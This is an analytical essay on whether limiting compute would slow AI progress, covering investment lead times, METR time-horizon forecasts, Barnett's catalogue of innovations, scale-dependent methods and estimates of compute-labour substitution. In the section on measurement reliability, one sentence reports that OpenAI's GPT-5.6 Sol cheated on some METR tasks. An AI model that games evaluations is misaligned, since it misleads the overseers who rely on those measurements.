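Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in compute would probably slow soon even if no government limited it. Investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they do not know what it would earn. They prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, then decide whether to pay for more after the developer releases the resulting product.

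Each round of investment takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes around half a year. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years and may also require a new power plant. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

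Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

They also give reasons to doubt this argument. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could speed up construction everywhere. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a product. So far, spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is still growing three- to fourfold a year, which is faster than the argument implies.

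The supply of chips is a firmer limit on compute growth. Epoch AI finds that worldwide chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, a developer whose compute growth fell from fourfold a year to that rate would progress about a third more slowly.

Training runs are also limited in length. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened frontier runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

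A developer could delay the effect of a slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, so their results are less accurate if a developer does this. In one appendix they take training to be a tenth of development compute. With that share and α/β near 1, a 10 percent increase in training compute raises E about as much as a 10 percent increase in experiment compute eventually does, while using far fewer chips. Capability could therefore hold up for some time while the search for better methods slowed.

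### The forecast, and what had happened by late 2026

To estimate the possible effects of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. OpenAI's compute would then stay close to its old trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly after that.

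In the forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80 percent horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen in the slow years after 2028.

The delays would also be longer if each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, and the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results may be a sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the projected delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven. Such a large change from a slight bend in the fitted line is a good reason not to take any of the dates literally.

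The compute side of the forecast has not yet been properly tested, since it predicts a slowdown only from about 2028. OpenAI's threefold growth in spending, combined with cheaper computing, implies compute growth at least as fast as the historical trend.

Time horizons, however, have grown faster than forecast. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours in April, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, which makes growth about 1.7 times as fast as the 218-day trend.

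Faster growth in compute explains only part of the drop in the time horizon's doubling time from 218 days to 129. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If progress sped up in strict proportion to compute growth, the doubling time would have fallen only to about 183 days.

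Some of the remaining acceleration may come from uses of compute that the model leaves out. Recent models use more compute to reason before they answer, and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Some of the acceleration may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Frontier models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 minutes during 2024, which is the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder.

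Whatever the cause, the 2033 date now looks much too late. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings from 17.4 hours. At 129 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. At the old rate they would reach it in early 2028, too soon for a slowdown that began that year to delay them much. A slowdown could delay the 80 percent horizon more. That horizon was about 3.1 hours for the same model, so a month is almost six doublings away, which would take until spring 2028 at the faster rate and until the second half of 2029 at the slower one.

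Time horizon measurements are becoming too unreliable to check these dates. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Metavert reports that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, could be from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date of a milestone by about five months at the current pace.

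Growth on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to growth on ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap also widened between June and October 2026. If horizons on real work are that much shorter, more of their growth still lies ahead, and a compute slowdown would delay that growth more.

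### Whether labour is ever the constraint

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main equation because they find it plausible that compute is the bottleneck, and because leaving it out keeps the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that the model therefore cannot produce a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve the methods behind AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Without a labour term, better AI researchers have no effect in the model, so progress on fixed hardware always slows down.

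The research group Forethought disagrees that compute would necessarily prevent such an acceleration. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute objection one of the strongest but finds it unconvincing.

If AI does all the research, and the amount of work it can do on given chips rises in proportion to S, better methods make further improvements harder to find but also supply more labour to find them. The disagreement then depends on how the equation's exponent on labour compares with β. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if the exponent is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The figures in the paper's appendix imply a labour exponent of about 0.64 times β. Progress would then still slow during a freeze, but only as much as it would without AI labour if β were about a third as large. The estimate is rough enough that the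 true ratio could be above 1, in which case progress would speed up.

The most direct evidence on whether labour matters is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If labour had never been a constraint, adding a lot of AI labour should have made little difference. The timing also fits METR's expectation, in its original time-horizon paper, that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

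The result has a wide margin of error, and METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The result is also partly compatible with the compute-only model, because an AI researcher that writes faster code or catches a bug before a run begins gets more experiments out of the same chips, which has the same effect as more experiment compute.

Human researchers may also remain scarce for some time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's later evaluations, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to study still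 takes human researchers, a developer cannot get all the research labour it needs by buying chips. That makes runaway progress on fixed hardware less likely, but it is also a reason to doubt that compute is the only constraint.

The assumption that progress is proportional to compute growth looks too strong, though dropping it may not weaken the conclusion by much. The 45 percent figure assumes a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour has been growing much faster than that. If total research labour grew fourfold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow capability growth by only about a third. But AI systems that do research need chips too, so their number would grow more slowly if compute did, and the slowdown would move back towards a half.

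## The view that cuts do little, and whether important ideas can be found in small experiments

If researchers can find good ideas in small experiments, algorithmic progress should continue even when compute is cut by much more than half, and the compute elasticity would be close to zero. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked for evidence in the history of the methods that modern models use. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to restrict advanced AI, concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

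### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when they were released and their developers had described them in detail. He counted a method, however famous, only if the developers had used it in their models or cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

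For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate two quantities. The first was the total number of operations used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. The second was hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform together. The Transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and all their experiments together took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, roughly a fiftieth of what OpenAI later used to train GPT-2.

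Nine of the 36 took almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check them in a short test without training a whole model. Some still need many chips to test. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many processors, took a negligible number of operations, but its inventors tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Among the innovations that did use a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware capacity required grew about 2.1-fold. Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

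Barnett found that even a strict cap, set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The innovations' compute requirements span more than five orders of magnitude, so the exact level of the cap matters little. Halving a cap of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly GPT-2's training compute, would rule out three more of the 36, and halving a cap of 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> would rule out six more.

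Barnett also expects researchers under a cap to adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones earlier and looking for ideas that need less compute. This should be feasible, because the experiments behind all 36 innovations in his catalogue used about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total, far less than the 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> used by a single frontier training run in 2025.

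### Other evidence that cheap research pays

Improvements in training data seem especially easy to find in small experiments. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports on models trained with methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Each model used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a two-hundredth of GPT-2's training compute. At this scale, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Greenblatt pointed out that researchers can find many of these data improvements just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

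These gains may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it learns more from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The experiment also measured progress on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and other benchmarks might have favoured different data.

A developer that is behind the frontier may need even less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing capability level fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author averaged the data. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the training compute could match an existing model about nine months later. But that developer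 could also learn from what the leaders had published, while a leader that lost its compute would have nobody to copy.

### Newer ideas and failed ones

The finding that half the innovations would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap averages over a decade in which experiments grew enormously. Sorting Barnett's catalogue by date gives a less reassuring picture:

| Date of the innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number within a cap of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations |
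|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than thirty times as much compute as the cap allows. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, because Barnett could estimate hardware capacity for only 23 of the 36 innovations, none of them from 2024. If the trends continue, he expects the median innovation that uses significant compute to take 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 2028.

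But researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need. One of the 2024 entries is DeepSeek's large test of a training method that OpenAI published in 2022. Barnett's figures therefore can't show how much compute an idea requires.

Barnett's figures also leave out most of the compute used to find each method. He counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and he acknowledges leaving out failed attempts, earlier work that the method built on, and most of the later tests in larger models. If finding each method took ten times the compute its paper reports, the GPT-2 cap would have allowed 15 of the 36 methods instead of 21. At a hundred times, it would have allowed 12, including the nine that took almost no operations.

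The unrecorded work is probably large. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other development work as on final training runs. Some of that money went to synthetic data and unreleased models, but the company would have had little reason to spend so much if small published experiments were nearly all that mattered.

A cap rules out experiments above a certain size, whereas a developer that loses half its compute can still run almost any experiment it ran before, but must run fewer of them or make some smaller. If ten ideas fail in small experiments for every one that works, a developer that can test only half as many ideas may find only half as many good ones. The compute elasticity could therefore be 0.45 or even higher, even if many successful ideas took little compute to find. It would be near zero only if developers were already testing nearly every worthwhile idea that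 can be tested with little compute.

Finally, Barnett gave every innovation equal weight. Missing half of them would do little harm if the missed ones were all small conveniences, but a lot if they included the Transformer.

### How a method can be worth 1.1x in a small run and 4x in a large one

The main objection to relying on small experiments is that many important improvements are scale-dependent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into specialised parts and uses only a few of them on each piece of text. In this example, a developer without the method would need 1.1 times as many operations to match a model trained with it in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and 4 times as many to match one trained with it in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

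One reason for such a pattern is that selecting which parts of the network to use adds overhead at any size. A small network has too little capacity for its parts to specialise much, so selecting among them brings little benefit.

If the benefit grows steadily between Davidson's two figures, it rises by a factor of about 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute. The table extends the same trend to smaller runs.

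| Operations in the training run | Compute the method saves |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.66x |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.85x |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.1x |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.8x |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.1x |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 4x |

A researcher who tried this method once, at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, would find that it made the model worse and might drop it. At 10<sup>20</sup>, the researcher would see a 10 percent gain, but differences in tuning could easily produce a gain of that size. For example, researchers long believed that an older way of updating a network's weights was much worse for Transformers than the usual one, until a 2025 study found that the gap was small with the right settings.

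The trend is easier to see than any single result. Someone who tested the method at 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations would see it go from harmful to slightly useful and might guess that it would keep improving. The three tests, with a comparison model for each, would together take about a tenth of GPT-2's training compute. So small experiments can reveal a method that works better at larger scales, if researchers measure accurately enough and the trend holds.

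### Where measured progress came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score.

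Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. A better way of encoding word positions improved it by 1.44x, and a newer activation function, a small calculation inside the network, by 1.17x. Multiplying all the separate estimates, including the change from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, gives 21.7x, but when the researchers compared the modern model directly with the LSTM, it was only 7.9x as efficient.

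In a comparison across sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the other kind of network grew by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer without its main post-2017 components improved almost as fast as the modern one, so those components seem to help about equally at every size tested.

Extending the trends to a typical large run of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360x:

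| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352x |
| Rebalancing model size against training data | 3.7x |
| All the other improvements included | 2.6x |

The two largest sources of algorithmic progress both depend on scale, and they account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain might be only about 20x, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

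The revised paper's estimate of 3,360x is far lower than the 20,000x that the first version implied for somewhat larger runs. It is still very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight chips over three days, so they had to extrapolate a long way. If the gap between the two networks' rates of improvement were a quarter smaller, the total would fall to 485x, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would rise to about 36,000x. The same two changes accounted for most of the gain across these variations.

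They may even have understated how much depends on scale, because they assumed that mixture of experts was worth 2x at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain increases with compute. They disagree widely about its size, with one estimating 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other 20x at 10<sup>20</sup>.

The same essay estimates how fast progress would have looked without larger training runs. By the first version's figures, software efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 at the scale of actual frontier runs. With every run held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, it doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress came from the Transformer. Progress was also slow in the Dwarkesh Podcast's small-scale experiments, where better data and methods together cut the compute needed by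 only about 1.57x a year. The usual estimate is about 3x, though the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference.

### Tests on small models at Chicago

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested some of these methods directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and gave every model of a given size the same number of training steps. They measured each method's value by comparing how many steps a model needed to reach the same score with and without it.

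They expected three methods to help at any scale. LayerNorm keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, RoPE encodes the positions of words, and FlashAttention reorganises calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. They expected the benefits of two others, multi-query attention and sparse attention, to depend on scale. Both simplify how a Transformer relates words to each other.

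| Method | Value in the smaller model | Value in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| RoPE | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, used the results in the Epoch AI essay that Greenblatt criticised. He contrasted the combined gain of about 3.5x with the 10x to 50x that other work had documented for compute-dependent advances.

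The comparison has two weaknesses. The 3.5x saving comes only from the smaller model, and the same three methods saved only 1.8x in the larger one. The gains of 10x and more come from published results that the team did not reproduce. For instance, the team's estimate of 20x to 50x for the Transformer is based on the original 2017 translation experiments, which were themselves small by today's standards.

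The results for the other two methods are consistent with scale-dependence, since both harmed the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. They may even have helped the larger model, because both ended with a lower prediction error than the unmodified version, which by the paper's own definition should have given them values above 1. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

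Counting operations also understates FlashAttention's value to a developer short of chips. FlashAttention left the number of operations almost unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### Finding an idea and profiting from it

When a method's benefits depend on scale, a shortage of compute can hurt a developer in two ways that many discussions conflate. Its researchers may never find out that the method works because they can't run large experiments, and even if they know about it, the developer may gain little from it without large training runs.

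The Transformer is among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute to develop, and it was already far more efficient than its rivals in its inventors' small experiments. A cap at GPT-2's compute would not have prevented its discovery, but it would have kept developers from getting most of the benefit, which came from training ever larger Transformers.

Finding a better balance between model size and training data took a lot of compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule in 2022, after experiments that took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, some fifty times GPT-2's training compute. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original study. Small experiments had produced a rule that looked sound but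 wasted more compute as training runs grew.

Developers also need large tests to reject ideas that only seem to work in small ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Filtering training data may be an example. A study that Forethought cites found that filtering helps in small runs, but that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

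How much a cut interferes with discovery depends on what counts as a small experiment. Davidson argued in 2025 that researchers could extrapolate from small tests. Josephson replied that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to reveal a promising scale-dependent method. A developer that loses half its chips can still run experiments of that size, but fewer of them. A developer limited to eight chips might repeatedly discard methods that would have worked at larger scale.

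If the main difficulty is benefiting from ideas rather than finding them, the size of training runs matters more than the amount of experiment compute. A developer limited only in its experiments would keep the benefit of every method it already knew. Limiting its training runs would reduce that benefit, even if its researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

Less compute may also make ideas harder to recognise. The advantage of a scale-dependent method grows with the size of training runs, so it takes less skill to notice in larger runs. In Forethought's example, nobody has invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it for long. By the same reasoning, a developer whose runs stop growing needs better judgement to find its next large improvement.

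### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale-dependence makes algorithmic progress look faster than it would be on fixed compute, but he thinks the effect is probably small. Its size depends on which older methods a developer compares its new ones with. If the comparison is with LSTMs, the measured progress includes everything the Transformer has gained from a decade of larger runs. But last year's methods already include the Transformer, so progress measured against them includes only recent changes and the effect of one year's growth in compute.

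He gives an example, again with invented numbers. A developer trains a model on 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3.

Part of that gain comes from the larger run. To exclude that part, the developer trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match the result, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. By this measure, software efficiency doubles about every nine months instead of every seven.

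In this example, about a quarter of each year's apparent progress depends on larger runs. That is far less than comparisons with LSTMs suggest, but if training compute stayed frozen for three years, software efficiency would rise about 16-fold instead of 37-fold. A one-off halving of compute would have a much smaller effect. With Davidson's figures for mixture of experts, a run half as large would lower the method's value from 4x to about 3.7x.

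His reply addresses how developers benefit from new methods, but not how researchers find them. The developer in his example discovered its 2026 methods through the experiments it ran in 2026. Holding the final run at its old size does not show which of those methods it would have found with less experiment compute. Scale-dependence could therefore reduce the value of known methods slightly but hinder the discovery of new ones more.

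Davidson based his view on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asked them to publish the figures that would test it. Recent disclosures do not include those figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses data from OpenAI on 13 models released since 2022. The data track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a fixed sample from the company's own code. A logarithmic version of this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Such curves combine the effects of larger training runs and of better methods and data. To separate these effects, a company would have to report how well its newest methods perform at last year's training scale.

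## Whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for lost compute

A developer that loses chips still has its researchers, who can put more thought into each experiment. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labour, a developer doing the same amount of research as cheaply as possible will use about σ percent less compute per researcher. If σ is near zero, the developer hardly adjusts, because extra thought can barely replace experiments. If σ is well above one, it switches readily from chips to people.

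### How σ changes the effect of a cut

Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula, known as CES:

research effort = [α × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α) × labour<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute and labour are measured relative to their levels before the cut, so both start at 1, and α is the compute elasticity at that point. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form that Greenblatt uses.

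If α is 0.45 and σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.43. Halving compute raises the compute term from 1 to 1.346, so the bracket becomes 0.45 × 1.346 + 0.55 = 1.156. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives 0.71, which is the 29 percent loss mentioned earlier.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. The last two columns show how much faster researchers would have to work to bring research effort back to its old level.

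| σ | Research effort after a halving | After a tenfold cut | Researcher speed that offsets a halving | Speed that offsets a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 11% | No speed is enough | No speed is enough |
| 0.7 | 71% | 27% | 2.2 times | No speed is enough |
| 1 | 73% | 35% | 1.8 times | 6.6 times |
| 2.58 | 76% | 51% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

Unless σ is close to zero, halving compute reduces research effort by about a quarter. The rows differ much more after a tenfold cut, because α changes as compute gets scarcer. With a σ of 0.7, α rises from 0.45 to 0.69 by the end of a tenfold cut, so losing each further chip does more damage. With a σ of 2.58, α falls to 0.17, since researchers by then do most of the work without experiments.

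For any σ below one, there is also a cut so deep that extra labour can't make up for it. If σ is 0.7, that happens once compute has fallen about 6.4-fold.

The first row assumes that labour and compute were in balance before the cut. If σ is near zero and a developer has more chips than its researchers can keep busy, losing the surplus doesn't slow research, but any further loss of chips reduces research proportionally.

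### Opposite answers from one data set

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, with estimates of its headcount, average pay and compute, and of the price of renting chips. Whitfill also worked on the time-horizon forecast discussed earlier.

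Over the decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute and σ is high. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if its relative price halved.

Their second version accounts for the fact that experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. It counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

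The same history supports both answers because the price of compute fell under one definition and rose under the other. A single calculation got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, but if it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, as companies do when they can't manage without it.

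Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, σ would be unaffected, because only changes over time affect it. But a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run. The second estimate then reflects only how headcount moved with prices, not how companies traded off researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

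The first estimate has better data behind it, but if the simple version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about the same, and instead σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. A σ of 2.58 also implies that, with α at 0.45, a developer with no experiment compute would keep 38 percent of its research effort, which is hard to believe in a field where researchers test nearly everything.

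If the second version were right, a developer that halved the compute for both its experiments and its training runs could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, each at half the size, so its research would not slow. If the developer halved only its experiment compute, its research effort would fall by about half. Researchers could reduce that loss by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this, and doubling it would fully offset a halving of experiment compute.

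### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

In the 2025 Forethought essay that rejects the compute objection, Davidson asks what happens when a developer gains an enormous amount of AI labour but no new chips. A compute cut raises a similar question, because losing nine-tenths of its chips raises a developer's ratio of labour to compute by as much as a tenfold increase in labour would.

The objection Davidson answers uses estimates of σ from other industries, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI had cited 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson converts such figures into a speed limit, the fastest that software could progress on today's chips with unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence. If labour and compute start out equally important, the limit is twice today's pace at a σ of 0.5, six times at about 0.71, and 32 times at 0.83. At a σ of 1, there is no limit.

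Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every layer of the software, most of which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He concedes that a sceptic can accept a low limit, and Forethought's own interviews give the sceptic some support. The average answer was a fivefold speedup from 900 times the labour, which corresponds to a σ of 0.71 in the formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland's tenfold figure for software alone corresponds to 0.83, the bottom of the range Davidson considers most likely.

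Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers who double software efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The sceptic replies that they need experiments near the size of the largest runs, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those they can run. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good reply to anyone who puts σ at zero, but it is weaker against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for scarcer experiments. Scale-dependent improvements also make progress look faster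 as training runs grow.

Several of Davidson's other points concern how well estimates from factories apply to AI research. Most studies follow cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it a thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers may think faster and better as well. The first point matters less for a compute cut, since halving compute changes the ratio by a factor of two, about the change those studies cover. On the second, a cleverer researcher may choose experiments better, but researchers learn much of how to choose experiments by running a lot of them. The data are also messy, as Davidson says, but that could as easily have made the estimates too high as too low.

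Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find a higher σ. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms can't use a sudden supply of labour well at first, but later invent ways of working that suit it. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI to reorganise research in days or weeks. But researchers have to find out whether a new way of working is better, and if that takes experiments, the shortage of compute slows the reorganisation too. Human researchers who lose chips would also need much longer than weeks to adapt.

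His last argument is that a developer needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments. It might extrapolate from small tests, build better software around existing models, or collect data from their use. But these routes also use compute, because the developer has to run the models to learn whether the software or data helped. A competitive developer has presumably already taken the easiest opportunities on each route.

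Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would start to limit progress only after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He still gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. For a cut in compute, any σ in his range gives nearly the same result as Cobb-Douglas. With α at 0.45, halving compute reduces research effort to 72 or 73 percent of its original level, and a tenfold cut reduces it to between 31 and 35 percent.

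### What METR found at Anthropic

All of these estimates were made before AI systems did much research. By late 2026 Anthropic had added a large amount of AI labour within about a year, which should provide some evidence of how much labour helps research when chips are limited.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval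 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later improvement look too fast, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's overall estimate was the doubling reported earlier.

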